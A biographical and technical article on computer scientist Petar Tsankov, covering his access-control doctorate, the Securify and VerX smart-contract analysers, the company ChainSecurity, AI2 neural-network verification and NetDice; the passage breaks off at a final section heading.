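# Petar Tsankov: from program analysis at ETH Zurich to chief executive of LatticeFlow AI

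## Education and the doctorate on access control

Petar Tsankov is a computer scientist and the co-founder and chief executive of LatticeFlow AI, a company that tests AI systems against laws and standards. Before that, he worked at ETH Zurich, the Swiss technical university, on ways to prove what software, computer networks and neural networks can and cannot do, and co-founded ChainSecurity, which audits programs run on blockchains. He had earlier written his doctorate on access control, the rules and devices that determine who may open a door or a file.

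On a staff page at ETH Zurich, Tsankov lists a bachelor's degree from Georgia Tech (2010), and a master's (2012) and a doctorate (2016) from ETH. He also lists a prize as Best Undergraduate Researcher in Computer Science at Georgia Tech. Short biographies elsewhere, such as Green Transition's *Dr. Petar Tsankov* and AI Data Analytics Network's *Petar Tsankov*, instead list the Best Student in Computer Science Award. These are probably different prizes, because at Georgia Tech's *18th Annual Honors & Awards Celebration* (2009), a year before Tsankov graduated, the College of Computing gave one prize to an outstanding undergraduate and another for outstanding undergraduate research. Tsankov's own wording, which matches the research prize, is safer to follow.

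In the doctoral thesis *Access Control with Formal Security Guarantees*, Tsankov (2016) asked how engineers can be certain that an access system lets in everyone it should and nobody else.

### Testing and proof

Tsankov's first papers were in program analysis, mostly on testing. Program analysis uses software to work out what a program can do, either from its code (static analysis) or from running it (dynamic analysis). *Execution Hijacking* (2011), written with Wei Jin, Alessandro Orso and Saurabh Sinha, concerned dynamic analysis. *SecFuzz* (2012), written with Mohammad Torabi Dashti and David Basin of ETH, applied fuzz testing to security protocols. In fuzz testing, the tester feeds a program many odd or malformed inputs and watches for failures. Testing can find faults but cannot show that none remain, because the next input might cause a failure. In formal verification, the goal is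 a mathematical proof that a system meets a stated requirement in every case the model covers.

A small policy from Tsankov's thesis makes the difference plain. It has two rules:

```
access(S) ← researcher(S)
access(S) ← access(T), gives-access(T, S)
```

Every researcher has access, and anyone with access can grant it to others. These two rules are written in Datalog, a logic language in which a computer derives new facts from given ones until nothing new follows. Suppose Ann is a researcher who grants access to Fred, and Fred grants access to Dave. Ann gets access under the first rule. Fred gets it under the second, and Dave gets it on another pass. A further pass adds nothing, so the computer stops, and no one else gets access.

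A test of these rules checks whether Dave gets in under one set of facts, but a proof has to cover every set of facts that could arise. Suppose no contractor may ever get access, and people can pass access on only to colleagues in their department who have taken a safety course. Nobody can foresee who will pass access to whom, but an analyst can ignore the course, assume that everybody passes access to every colleague in their department, and run the rules on that assumption. Because neither rule contains a "not", extra facts can only add people. The result is an over-approximation, a set that contains everyone who could ever get in and perhaps some who could not. If the set contains no contractor, then no contractor will ever get in. This analysis is sound, meaning that whatever it declares safe really is safe, but it can raise false alarms because the set may include a contractor who could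 never have taken the course.

Tsankov later used Datalog again in Securify, a tool that checks programs stored on blockchains.

### BelLog and its four answers

Several people may have authority over the same file, each with their own policy, and these policies may clash or fail to cover a request. Ordinary Datalog has only the values true and false, so Tsankov designed BelLog, which extends stratified Datalog to the four truth values of the logician Nuel Belnap: true, false, missing information and conflicting information. "Stratified" means that the rules are arranged in layers and a "not" applies only to facts from lower layers. In an access policy, the four values mean grant, deny, gap and conflict.

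Take a single request. Fred wants to open the file foo.txt on a system where several research projects keep their data. Two project leaders, Piet and Ann, each have a policy, and each policy counts only for that leader's own folders. The administrator pools the two answers and then settles whatever is still open:

| Piet's policy | Ann's policy | Pooled answer | Administrator's decision |
|---|---|---|---|
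| grant | grant or gap | grant | grant |
| deny | deny or gap | deny | deny |
| grant | deny | conflict | grant only if Fred is a project leader |
| gap | gap | gap | grant only if the file is public |

One requirement for this policy is that, when the leaders' policies conflict, anyone who is not a project leader must be denied access. An engineer might test this with a conflict and a request from Fred, who is not a leader, and the policy correctly denies it. Checking all requests reveals a case this test misses, in which the system has no information on whether Fred is a leader. The policy tries to resolve the conflict by checking Fred's status, finds a gap, and applies the rule for gaps, which grants him access if the file is public. Tsankov shows that the requirement holds for any set of users and files if the system always has a yes or a no on who is a leader.

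More general guarantees are harder to compute. Checking one request takes polynomial time in the size of the input. Checking every request over a fixed set of users and files is co-NP-complete, so the known methods need exponential time in the worst case. Checking every request over every possible set of users and files is undecidable, meaning no algorithm can settle all cases. Tsankov proved that this last problem becomes decidable if each input attribute describes a single person or thing.

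Running a BelLog policy takes little computation by comparison. Tsankov translated every four-valued statement into a pair of ordinary Datalog statements, so a policy of *n* rules becomes 2*n* Datalog rules, which an existing Datalog engine can evaluate. If the engine derives both statements in a pair, the value is grant. If it derives neither, the value is deny, and if it derives only one, the value is gap or conflict, depending on which one. With 10,000 users, the slowest policy in the experiments took 5.4 milliseconds per request on average.

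### An attacker who causes failures

The thesis opens with an example of why a correct policy is still not enough. An airport has a terminal and an air traffic control room. The gate to the control room should open for employees, except those whose credentials the administrator has revoked, and a central server holds the list of revoked credentials. The policy does not specify what the gate should do when it cannot reach the server. The outcome then depends on the failure handler, code that engineers usually write separately from the policy.

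Tsankov combined the two. A failed query gets the value "gap", and "employee and not revoked" then also evaluates to gap. Another BelLog operator sets the answer that replaces it. The attacker in this model can make any query to an outside source fail, for instance by jamming a wireless link, but cannot forge credentials or replay old answers.

Denying access when in doubt does not solve the problem, because an attacker who can shut every turnstile in a stadium can trap the crowd inside. Caution can even let the wrong people in, as it could under drafts of version 3.0 of XACML, an industry standard for writing access policies. Under those drafts, systems had to discard any policy that they could not evaluate or whose authority they could not confirm. Suppose that Ann's policy grants a request, Bob's denies it, and a denial should win. An attacker who blocks the check on Bob's authority makes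 the system drop Bob's policy, and the request goes through. The standards committee found this flaw itself, and Tsankov reproduced it in BelLog.

Another, less obvious flaw arose in a shared computing system where an owner can give access to someone who can then pass it on, and a server records which grants have been revoked. If the server can't be reached, the system must admit only people who received access directly from the owner. The natural way to code this is to keep the owner's direct grants whenever the revocation check fails. Suppose Piet, the owner, gives access to Ann, and Ann gives it to Fred. If Fred blocks the check on Piet's grant to Ann, the code keeps that grant, confirms that Ann hasn't revoked Fred's access, and lets Fred in, even though he didn't receive access directly from Piet. Tsankov acknowledges that the attack went unnoticed until the code's logic was written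 in BelLog.

For the repaired version, the tool proved in 149 seconds that the requirement holds for every input drawn from eight names. With nine names it did not finish in reasonable time. The proof covers only a tiny system, and the size matters because the attack needs three people, so a check limited to two names would have missed it. A simpler example, with lists of permitted users for a web application, scaled to a thousand names in about half a minute.

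Tsankov, Marinovic and colleagues had first published this part of the work as *Fail-Secure Access Control* (2014).

### Computing the policy for every lock

For buildings, Tsankov had the machine write the access policies, rather than only check policies written by an engineer. People who run a building think about access to the whole building, but each electronic lock controls only one door. In the thesis's example, a small office has a main entrance into a lobby and a side entrance into a corridor, which leads to a meeting room and a bureau. Visitors must be able to reach the meeting room between 8 a.m. and 8 p.m., but only through the lobby. Opening the side entrance to visitors would let them reach the meeting room but violate the requirement by letting them bypass the lobby.

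The method starts from a graph in which rooms are nodes and locks are edges. The engineer states the requirements in a language based on computation tree logic, which can express claims about branching paths, such as "there is a route from the street to the meeting room on which every lock opens for a visitor". Each lock gets a template with blanks for roles, times and similar conditions. The program combines the graph, requirements and templates into one formula and passes it to a solver, which searches for values to fill the blanks. The program tries short templates first and uses longer ones only if those fail. For the small office, the side entrance opens for anyone who is not a visitor and enters a correct PIN, the main entrance opens for everyone between 8 am and 8 pm, and the bureau opens only for employees.

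Tsankov proved the method sound: if the program returns a set of lock policies, together they meet every requirement. If it reports failure, no policies of that template's shape would work, though a longer template still might. He then tried it on three real buildings, two of them with the lock maker Kaba, and averaged the running time over ten runs:

| Building | Requirements | Control points | Spaces | Average time |
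|---|---|---|---|---|
| ETH computer science building, main floor | 14 | 127 | 66 | 10.32 s |
| Corporate office | 10 | 41 | 20 | 25.30 s |
| Airport terminal | 15 | 32 | 13 | 1.92 s |

The university floor has three times as many control points as the corporate office but took less than half the time, so running time does not depend only on the number of control points. That number still matters at scale. When Tsankov added floors to the corporate building, computing up to 600 lock policies took just under ten hours. That seems tolerable for a job needed only when the walls or the rules change, and Tsankov notes that most protected buildings have fewer than 500 control points. A more serious restriction is that the program cannot produce the delegated and combined policies that BelLog was designed for, because searching for them would have taken far too much computation.

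### David Basin, IBM and Martin Vechev

Tsankov thanks David Basin as "my advisor" in the thesis acknowledgments. Basin was also the examiner, with Lujo Bauer, Srdjan Capkun, Michael Huth and Mohammad Torabi Dashti as co-examiners, and he co-wrote all three papers the thesis is based on. Martin Vechev, the ETH professor with whom Tsankov did most of his later research, had none of these roles. In Green Transition's short biography, however, Tsankov works with Vechev during both the doctorate and the postdoctoral years. AI Data Analytics Network's places his work on neural networks in the doctorate, though the thesis contains none.

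Tsankov began working with Vechev before finishing his doctorate. From May to August 2014 he was an intern at IBM's T.J. Watson Research Center in New York, where he worked on functionality-aware security enforcement. In 2016 he, Marco Pistoia, Omer Tripp, Vechev and Pietro Ferrara published a paper with that title. The shared topic suggests that the paper grew out of the internship. Vechev had also worked at the centre, but not at the same time as Tsankov. He left in 2011, according to *Prof. Martin Vechev*, a profile by INSAIT, the institute he helped to found in Bulgaria.

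Tsankov then joined Vechev's group at ETH, now the Secure, Reliable, and Intelligent Systems Lab, as a senior researcher and lecturer. Judging by the publications listed at ETH Zurich, the move came at about the end of the doctorate. Of Tsankov's three papers from 2017, two are with Vechev and one is with Basin. Vechev co-authored every listed paper from 2018 on.

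## Securify, VerX and the company ChainSecurity

In Vechev's group, Tsankov applied Datalog and over-approximation to smart contracts. A smart contract is a program stored and run on a blockchain, a ledger that many computers keep in agreement without a central operator. The contracts he studied run on Ethereum, whose currency is ether. Programmers usually write them in Solidity, which a compiler translates into bytecode, the low-level instructions that Ethereum's computers execute.

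Many contracts hold money and pay it out automatically, which makes their bugs expensive. Anyone may call a contract's public functions, thieves included, and nobody can correct the code once it is on the blockchain. In July 2017 an attacker stole about $30 million worth of ether through a flaw in a popular wallet from the company Parity. Tsankov, Gervais and colleagues (2018), in *SECURIFY*, reduced the faulty code to a few lines, which look roughly like this:

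```
initWallet(newOwner):
    owner = newOwner

withdraw(amount):
    if the caller is owner, send amount to owner
```

The programmers meant `initWallet` to run only when someone created the wallet, but any user could call it. A thief needed two calls, the first to become the owner and the second to withdraw the whole balance. The check in `withdraw` worked as intended but did not stop the theft, because by then the thief was the owner.

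### How Securify checks a contract

The broken requirement is that for every slot in a contract's storage, there must be at least one user who cannot write to it. No algorithm can decide whether such requirements hold for every possible contract, so Securify, the tool that Tsankov and colleagues built, checks simpler conditions on the code that are enough to show that a requirement is met or that it is broken.

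Securify first decompiles the bytecode. Ethereum's instructions work on a stack of unnamed values, which makes it hard to see where a value came from. Securify rewrites the instructions as assignments to named variables and works out constants in advance where it can. In the wallet, one variable then holds the new owner's address and another holds 0, the number of the slot where the contract keeps `owner`. A store instruction writes the address to that slot.

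Next, Securify passes a description of these instructions to a Datalog engine, which derives further facts about them. Two of its rules work out which instructions can run after which others:

```
MayFollow(A, B) ← Follow(A, B)
MayFollow(A, B) ← MayFollow(A, C), Follow(C, B)
```

They have the same form as the thesis's rules for passing on access to a colleague. Other rules derive what each value may depend on. A value may depend on the caller's address if the contract computes it from that address, or if a test on the address decides whether the assignment runs. The rules are meant to over-approximate, so if the engine finds no dependence of a write on the caller, there should be none.

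In the last step, Securify compares the facts with two kinds of pattern for each requirement. A match with a violation pattern means that the contract breaks the requirement, and a match with a compliance pattern means that it meets it. The violation pattern for restricted writes is:

```
some write at line L to slot X, where
    X does not depend on the caller, and
    whether L runs does not depend on the caller
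```

The assignment in `initWallet` always writes to slot 0, and the code does not check the caller's address first. If one user can make the write, any user can, so Securify highlights the instruction as a definite violation.

The compliance pattern in the paper requires the caller's address to determine the slot of every write. A contract that keeps each user's balance in a slot computed from that user's address would pass. If a programmer repaired the wallet by letting only the current owner run `initWallet`, the write would depend on the caller, so the violation pattern would no longer match. But the slot would still be 0, so the compliance pattern wouldn't match either. Securify would then issue a warning, meaning that it could neither prove nor disprove the requirement and a person should check, though in this case the warning would be a false alarm. The released tool had a second compliance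 pattern for such cases, which accepts a write if a test determined by the caller always comes first.

Other patterns also came from disasters. In 2016 an attacker drained a fund known as the DAO, which sent ether to investors before reducing their recorded balances. A payment on Ethereum can start the recipient's own code, so the attacker's code could request the same money many times before the fund updated its records. The corresponding requirement, "no writes after calls", forbids a contract from changing its storage after it has called another account. Another requirement concerns contracts that accept ether but have no instruction for sending it out. Money in many wallets froze in this way in November 2017, when a user removed a library that the wallets relied on for withdrawals.

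### Results on real contracts

Tsankov and colleagues ran Securify on 24,594 contracts from the Ethereum blockchain, which together contained 46,106 calls and 56,346 writes to storage. The analysis took an average of about 30 seconds per contract.

| Requirement | Proved safe | Definite violation | Warning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average over all requirements | 55.5% | 29.3% | 15.2% |
| No writes after calls | 90.9% | 6.5% | 2.6% |

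Users of existing tools had to sort every alarm by hand. Securify proved that about two-thirds of its alarms were violations, so users had to sort only the remaining third. However, the percentages are mostly shares of instructions, and a violation does not always let someone steal money. Some fields have to be open to everyone, and a write after a call is harmless if the contract blocks repeated calls another way. The results therefore do not show that nearly a third of Ethereum's contracts were open to theft.

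To check the verdicts, the team read through the results for 100 contracts that users had uploaded to Securify's website in 2018, taking the first 100 in alphabetical order with at most 200 lines of code. All the definite violations and proofs of safety were correct. Every warning for "no writes after calls" also pointed to a real violation, but about half the warnings were false alarms for the requirements on who can trigger a payment and on whether a payment depends on the order of transactions. The sample was small, with only 67 calls, of which Securify found that 20 (29.9%) ignored a possible error.

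The team used the same 100 contracts to compare Securify with Oyente and Mythril, two tools based on symbolic execution. This technique follows individual paths through a program, using symbols in place of actual inputs and a solver to find which inputs lead down each path. It can miss faults on paths it doesn't explore. Oyente missed 72.9% of the violations involving transaction order, and Mythril missed 65.6% of the payments that any user could trigger. Neither tool missed any violations involving reentrancy, the fault behind the DAO theft.

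The comparison probably favors Securify, because its own requirements defined what counted as a violation and the contracts came from its own users, who often uploaded faulty code on purpose to try it out. Securify also could not check for numerical errors such as overflow, where a number grows too large for its storage and wraps around, while Oyente and Mythril could. When Tsankov and his colleagues audited contracts for clients, they ran every available tool and then examined the results by hand.

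They acknowledge other limits too. Securify assumes that every instruction can run, so it may report a violation in dead code. Its built-in patterns are also generic. One checks that a contract tests whether a payment failed, but it cannot check that the contract then handles the failure correctly. An auditor can write extra patterns for a particular contract, for example to check that a sensitive payment depends on the owner's address.

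### Problems with soundness

Tsankov and colleagues said Securify could prove contracts safe, but they did not prove that its Datalog rules capture how Ethereum behaves. Schneidewind and others found counterexamples to 13 of Securify's 17 patterns. *HORSTIFY* (Holler, Biewer and Schneidewind, 2023) then traced the causes and showed that the rules sometimes fail to capture Ethereum's behavior.

One flaw concerns the second compliance pattern, which accepts a write if the caller determines the result of an earlier test. Holler and colleagues wrote a contract that multiplies the caller's address by zero and checks whether the result is zero. Every caller passes, so anyone can write to the field, but Securify classified the write as safe. It treated the test as determined by the caller because the caller's address appears in it. Securify over-approximates dependences, which can show that a dependence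 is absent but not that one is present, as this pattern requires.

A second flaw led Securify to misjudge a real lottery contract. The contract pays anyone who guesses a number computed partly from the time recorded in the current block, the batch of transactions being added to the blockchain. Whoever assembles the block can choose that time within limits, and so influence the number. Securify found the payout independent of the time. It lost track of where a value came from when a program stored the value at a memory address that Securify could not work out in advance and later read from an address that it could. It also overlooked information that passed through calls to other contracts or through the remaining amount of gas, the fee for computation.

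Holler and colleagues built an analyser, HoRStify, on Securify's approach and proved it sound, assuming that a contract does not run out of gas and that nobody can make it write to storage by calling back into it during a call. They then ran both tools on 720 real contracts, and both finished without an error or a timeout on 634. They tested for restricted writes and for payments that do not depend on the block's time, and inspected every disagreement by hand. In 29 cases Securify reached a firm verdict that HoRStify did not. Securify was wrong in 15 of these, and HoRStify was too cautious in the other 14.

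In nine of the 15 errors, Securify reported a definite violation of restricted writes where there was none, which wastes a reviewer's time. In the other six, it reported that a payment did not depend on the block's timestamp when it did, which could cost somebody money. Nine errors in 634 contracts is a rate of about 1.4%, low enough that the earlier check of 100 contracts could have missed the problem by chance. Securify is therefore not sound, although its firm verdicts for these two requirements were usually right on ordinary contracts. They would be much less reliable for a contract written specifically to pass the check. HoRStify's more careful analysis made it slower, averaging 7.1 seconds per contract against 3.1 for Securify.

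ETH Zurich no longer supports the original Securify and directs users to its successor, *Securify v2.0*, which checks for 37 kinds of problem. Tsankov is one of five people credited with it. Ecosyste.ms' *Securify v2.0*, a record of the code repository, dates its creation to January 2020 and its latest update to May 2025, with 36 issues open at the time. The repository shows only 17 sets of changes, and its instructions are for a 0.5-series version of Solidity. It seems to be research code that gets occasional updates rather than active maintenance.

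### VerX and rules specific to one contract

Some rules apply to only one contract. For example, a crowdfunding contract might have a rule that investors can claim refunds only if the campaign never raised 10,000 ether, which no generic pattern covers. *VerX* (Permenev, Dimitrov and colleagues, 2019) presented a tool that automatically proves that a contract obeys such rules. Tsankov was the third of the paper's five authors. The auditor writes the rule in an extended form of Solidity with words such as "always" and "once", because the rule concerns the contract's whole history. The proof is difficult because a contract can process any number of transactions. VerX follows each transaction exactly, by symbolic execution, but between transactions it keeps only the answers to a fixed list of yes-or-no questions, such as whether investors have put in 10,000 ether. These answers have finitely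 many combinations, so the tool can explore all those that might arise.

In the paper's example, the contract must never both refund investors and pay the organiser, but the programmer forgot to stop investments after the deadline. VerX found a sequence of five transactions that breaks this rule. The campaign closes short of its goal and an investor takes a refund. Someone then invests enough to reach the goal, the campaign is closed again as a success, and the organiser withdraws the money. Mythril and another symbolic tool, Manticore, failed to find the fault within five hours.

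Permenev and colleagues tested VerX on 83 requirements from 12 real projects and the crowdfunding example. It proved all 83, and for 77 it found the necessary questions without help from the user. The team used corrected versions of the contracts, in which every requirement held, so the result measures how well VerX proves true requirements, not how many bugs it finds. The time needed ranged from an average of 29 seconds per requirement in the easiest group to about eleven and a half hours for a project called Mana. The paper gives an average of about 20 minutes for the harder requirements, but the average calculated from its figures for each project is nearly an hour and a half. VerX is limited to contracts in which calls back from outside cannot produce new behaviour. Most real contracts meet this condition, according to Permenev and colleagues, but the DAO did not.

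### ChainSecurity

The VerX paper lists Permenev and Tsankov as members of both ETH and ChainSecurity, the company that commercialized this research. According to PwC Switzerland (2020), ChainSecurity was founded as an ETH spin-off in October 2017. In his slides for the talk *Security analysis of smart contracts in Datalog*, Tsankov used the title "Co-founder and Chief Scientist". Other early leaders were Hubert Ritzdorf, the chief technology officer, and Matthias Egli, the chief operating officer.

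By the time of the Securify paper, Tsankov and colleagues had used the tool in 38 commercial audits over about a year, adding patterns as they went. ChainSecurity also ran a public version that scanned more than 22,000 contracts, and the Ethereum Foundation, a non-profit that supports the network, paid for six months of further development. According to PwC Switzerland, ChainSecurity had worked for more than 75 blockchain businesses by January 2020. Ledger Insights' *PwC adds Swiss blockchain security firm’s team* lists Paxos, which issues digital currency, and the blockchain project Polkadot among them.

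In January 2019, ChainSecurity made its best-known discovery, that Ethereum's imminent Constantinople upgrade would endanger contracts that had been safe until then. The upgrade would have lowered the gas fee for some writes to storage. Many contracts relied on the old fee, because an ordinary payment gave the recipient's code too little gas to change anything. With the lower fee, an attack like the one on the DAO would have become possible again. CoinDesk's *PwC Switzerland Incorporates ChainSecurity Team to Expand Blockchain Audit Tools* reported that the discovery delayed the upgrade.

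A year later the team moved to PwC Switzerland. News outlets disagreed about the kind of deal. Greater Zurich Area's *PwC Switzerland taking over ChainSecurity AG* described a buy-out, while CoinDesk, which counted seven engineers, thought it seemed like an acquisition "in all but name". PwC Switzerland announced that the team was joining, and ChainSecurity used the same wording in a statement quoted by TokenPost. Neither mentioned a purchase of the company or its shares. The safest description is that PwC hired the staff and took on their auditing work. That November, in PwC Switzerland's presentation *Decentralized Finance* (2020), the team still introduced itself as a former ETH spin-off.

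The arrangement lasted a little over a year. The Org's online career profiles *Hubert Ritzdorf* and *Matthias Egli* list both men at ChainSecurity again from April 2021, and Ritzdorf's lists him at PwC until that month. ChainSecurity's *High-assurance audits trusted by Tier-1 DeFi* confirms the broad sequence, describing a company founded by ETH researchers and "refined within PwC Switzerland", but does not say when or on what terms the team left. The company again sells audits under its own name, and it reports that the Ethereum Foundation later chose it to review another change to the network.

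Tsankov does not seem to have returned with them. An older ChainSecurity staff page lists Ritzdorf and Egli as well as Permenev and Dimitrov, the first two names on the VerX paper, but not Tsankov. The last paper with Tsankov's name on ETH Zurich's list of blockchain papers is from 2020 and is about keeping data in smart contracts private.

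## Verifying neural networks and computer networks

In Vechev's group, Tsankov also worked on proofs about neural networks. A neural network that classifies images takes the brightness of each pixel as a number and passes these numbers through layers of simple units called neurons. The last layer scores each possible label, and the network's answer is the label with the highest score. Small changes to the image can alter that answer. In *AI2*, Gehr, Mirman and colleagues (2018) give the example of a handwritten 0 that a network classified as a 9 after an attacker added noise. They set out to prove that no change of a given kind and size to a given image can alter the answer, a property called local robustness.

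One handwritten 8 in the paper has 84 bright pixels, and the question is whether the network still classifies the image as an 8 however much brighter any of those pixels become. If the computer stores each pixel as a 64-bit number, there are more than 10^1154 possible brightened images, too many for anyone to test one by one.

### Boxes and zonotopes

The AI2 tool uses abstract interpretation, which runs a program on sets of values, described by simple shapes, instead of on single values. The first shape contains every changed image. For each layer, AI2 then computes a new shape that contains every possible result. If every point in the final shape gives the label 8 the highest score, the network classifies all the changed images as an 8. This over-approximation makes the method sound, but a shape that is too large can make a proof fail.

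A tiny network shows why the choice of shape matters. Most neurons in AI2's networks add up their inputs, each multiplied by a weight, and then apply a function called ReLU, which keeps positive numbers as they are and turns negative numbers into 0. Suppose there are two inputs, x1 and x2, each between 0 and 1, and two neurons:

```
h1 = ReLU(x1 + x2)
h2 = ReLU(x1 + x2 + 0.5)
```

Neither sum is ever negative, so ReLU changes nothing and h2 is always exactly 0.5 more than h1.

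The simplest shape is a box, which records a separate interval for each number. Since x1 + x2 lies between 0 and 2, h1 lies in [0, 2] and h2 in [0.5, 2.5]. From these intervals alone, h2 − h1 could be anywhere from 0.5 − 2 = −1.5 to 2.5 − 0 = 2.5. The box cannot even show that h2 is larger than h1, because it does not record that both neurons have the same inputs.

A zonotope does record this. It describes each number as a fixed centre plus multiples of shared unknowns, here e1 and e2, which can each take any value between −1 and 1:

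```
x1 = 0.5 + 0.5·e1
x2 = 0.5 + 0.5·e2
h1 = 1.0 + 0.5·e1 + 0.5·e2
h2 = 1.5 + 0.5·e1 + 0.5·e2
```

Subtracting h1 from h2 cancels the unknowns and leaves exactly 0.5. If h1 and h2 were the scores of two labels, the zonotope would prove that the second label always scores higher, but the box would not.

Polyhedra, which can have any arrangement of flat sides, fit even more tightly. For one set of four points in the paper, the box contains nine points with whole-number coordinates, the zonotope seven and the polyhedron five. But using polyhedra took several days even on the smallest networks, so zonotopes were the practical compromise.

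### When the sign is unknown

Zonotopes handle sums exactly, but ReLU is harder when its input, *v*, could be positive or negative. In that case, AI2 splits the zonotope into a part where *v* is at least 0, which ReLU leaves unchanged, and a part where *v* is negative, in which ReLU replaces *v* with 0. AI2 then covers both results with a single new zonotope and moves on to the next neuron.

Both steps can add impossible points. A piece cut from a zonotope is often not a zonotope, so AI2 has to replace it with a slightly larger zonotope. The covering step adds more impossible points. If *v* runs from −1 to 1, the graph of ReLU(*v*) is a bent line, flat up to 0 and then rising to 1. A zonotope has no dents, so one that contains the whole line must also contain the point halfway between its ends, where *v* is 0 and the output is 0.5, although the true output there is 0. Errors like this can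 build up from layer to layer until AI2 can no longer prove a property that is true of the network.

Keeping the two pieces separate would avoid the covering step, but the number of pieces could double at every neuron. AI2 can therefore be set to keep a limited number of zonotopes, such as 64, and merge two nearby ones whenever it exceeds that limit.

### What AI2 could prove

Gehr and colleagues trained networks on two standard image collections, MNIST (handwritten digits) and CIFAR-10 (small colour photographs). The largest network had about 53,000 neurons and was convolutional, meaning that it slides small filters across the image. The largest fully connected network, in which every neuron takes input from the whole previous layer, had 1,800 neurons.

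For each collection, they chose ten images and six limits on brightening, which made 60 properties. On a brightness scale from 0 to 1, the widest limit was 0.085, which lets every pixel at or above 0.915 brighten independently. For both convolutional networks, AI2 proved every property at the narrowest limit, 0.001, and at least one at the widest. It finished within 90 seconds on the MNIST network and within an hour on the CIFAR-10 network.

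Zonotopes proved many more properties than boxes. For the MNIST convolutional network, zonotopes proved 80% of the properties at limits of 0.025 and 0.045, where boxes proved none. For the largest fully connected MNIST network, zonotopes proved 43 of the 60 properties and boxes proved 11. An unproved property may still be true, so these figures are lower bounds on the networks' robustness.

The team compared AI2 with Reluplex, the leading verifier at the time, which Guy Katz and colleagues had published in 2017. Reluplex uses a solver to search for an input that breaks the property. Given enough time, it either proves the property or finds a counterexample, whereas AI2 can only prove it or give up. On networks of up to 600 neurons, the two tools proved roughly the same properties. With a limit of one hour per property, AI2 pulled ahead on the larger MNIST networks:

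| Fully connected network | Proved by AI2 (up to 64 zonotopes) | Proved by Reluplex |
|---|---|---|
| 1,200 neurons | 57 of 60 | 3 of 60 |
| 1,800 neurons | 45 of 60 | 0 of 60 |

Without the time limit, Reluplex often needed more than 24 hours. That test favours AI2 because it covered only properties that AI2 had already proved. Reluplex also found counterexamples for some properties of the largest network, which AI2 cannot do. Still, the gap in speed is too wide for the choice of properties to explain it, and Reluplex could not handle convolutional networks.

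The team also used AI2 to compare defences, which are ways of training a network to resist attack. The attack in this test computes a direction in which to change the pixels and takes one step that way. For 20 images, the team looked for the longest step that AI2 could prove harmless. The average was 0.026 for an undefended network, 0.031 and 0.042 for two defences, and 0.209 for a third. The third defence, by Aleksander Madry and colleagues, trains the network on stronger, repeated attacks. Each proof covers changes along a single line, so even the best of these networks might fail if an attacker changed the pixels in another way.

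### Was it the first?

A speaker biography on the events site b2match says that Tsankov "created the world's first scalable system for verifying deep neural networks". AI2 had six authors: Timon Gehr, Matthew Mirman, Dana Drachsler-Cohen, Tsankov, Swarat Chaudhuri and Vechev. The names are not in alphabetical order, which usually means that the first author did the largest share of the work. Tsankov's own staff page at ETH Zurich more accurately lists AI2 among the systems he "co-developed".

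The biography's word "first" also needs qualifying. Luca Pulina and Armando Tacchella published a method for verifying neural networks in 2010, though Gehr and colleagues note that it had succeeded only on a network with six neurons. Reluplex also came before AI2 and handled networks with hundreds of neurons. Gehr and colleagues make the narrower claim that AI2 is "the first sound and scalable analyzer for deep neural networks", and their results on convolutional networks support it. The biography could fairly say that Tsankov helped create the first verifier that could handle networks of this kind and size.

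Others in the group soon improved on AI2. *Fast and Effective Robustness Certification* (Singh, Gehr and colleagues, 2018) presented DeepZ, which replaced AI2's general-purpose operations on zonotopes with approximations designed for neural networks. DeepZ handled a network with 88,500 hidden neurons and accounted for computers' rounding errors, whereas AI2's proof of soundness assumes exact arithmetic. *An Abstract Domain for Certifying Neural Networks* (Singh, Gehr and colleagues, 2019) presented DeepPoly and used it to prove that some networks give the same answer when the image rotates. Tsankov was not an author of either paper. By 2025, leading verifiers such as α,β-CROWN could handle some image classifiers with millions of parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network), but large language models have billions.

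### How likely a computer network is to work

In these years Tsankov also worked on verifying computer networks. Routers pass data along until it reaches its destination, and they choose the path by following shared protocols. Under OSPF, which is used within one organisation's network, every link has a weight and traffic takes the path with the lowest total weight. Under BGP, separate networks exchange information about which destinations they can reach. Engineers set how each router applies these protocols in a configuration file, and a mistake in one file can cut off customers elsewhere. Verifying a network means proving from these files how the routers will forward traffic, ideally before engineers install the files.

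Tsankov's first papers on this subject, written in 2017 and 2018 with Ahmed El-Hassany, Laurent Vanbever and Vechev, were about computing configuration files from a list of requirements, rather than verifying existing files. He had done the same for door locks in his thesis.

Most verifiers report only whether a property holds. *A General Approach to Network Configuration Verification* (Beckett, Gupta and colleagues, 2017), for example, translates a network's configurations into a logical formula to check properties for every set of routes that outside networks might announce. Some tools can also prove that a customer stays connected if any one link fails. But companies often promise a connection for a percentage of the time, such as 99.99%, and checking for one failed link does not show whether they will keep that promise. Samuel Steffen of ETH reports in *NetDice verifies your SLAs using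 probabilistic analysis* (APNIC, 2020) that ETH researchers surveyed 52 network operators, who regarded calculating such probabilities as useful but very hard.

Steffen, Gehr, Tsankov, Vanbever and Vechev built NetDice to calculate the probability that a network property holds when links can fail, and described it in *Probabilistic Verification of Network Configurations* (2020). This probability is the sum of the probabilities of all combinations of working and broken links in which the property holds, but 200 links have more than 10^60 combinations. NetDice avoids checking most of them by finding "cold" links, whose failure cannot affect the property.

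Suppose that data can go from A to B through C or, by a longer route, through D. Each of the four links fails independently with a probability of 0.001, the value in the example on the tool's GitHub page. The calculation then goes as follows:

1. While both links through C work, traffic goes that way, whatever happens to the other two. The links through D are cold, so one step covers four of the 16 combinations. Their total probability is 0.999 × 0.999 = 0.998001.
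2. If a link through C fails, traffic goes through D, provided both links there work. This adds 0.001999 × 0.998001, or about 0.001995.
3. The total is about 0.999996, so A can reach B more than 99.99% of the time.

The remaining combinations have a total probability of about 0.000004. A user who needs an answer to within 0.0001 can ignore them, which saves a lot of work in a large network. The same calculation shows that traffic takes the shorter route only 99.8% of the time, which an operator may accept.

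Cold links are easy to find when OSPF alone determines the path. When BGP offers several exits from the network, routers may choose between them by their OSPF distance, so the failure of a link that carried none of the traffic can still change which exit the traffic takes. Most of the work on NetDice went into an algorithm that finds cold links correctly in such cases. NetDice can check whether data arrives, passes through a particular router, loops or overloads a link.

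APNIC reported that NetDice can check a 99.99% promise within minutes in networks with hundreds of links. The accuracy of the answer depends on the failure rates the operator enters, and NetDice supports a limited set of protocols. It also assumes that routers do not reroute traffic to avoid congestion, though some modern networks do.

ETH Zurich lists the paper as winner of the Best Student Paper Award at SIGCOMM 2020, a leading conference on computer networks. Microsoft lists the same award for *GRoot* by Kakarla, Beckett and colleagues (2020), a paper on verifying the system that translates internet names into addresses. The two papers may have shared the award.

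### Testing the verifiers

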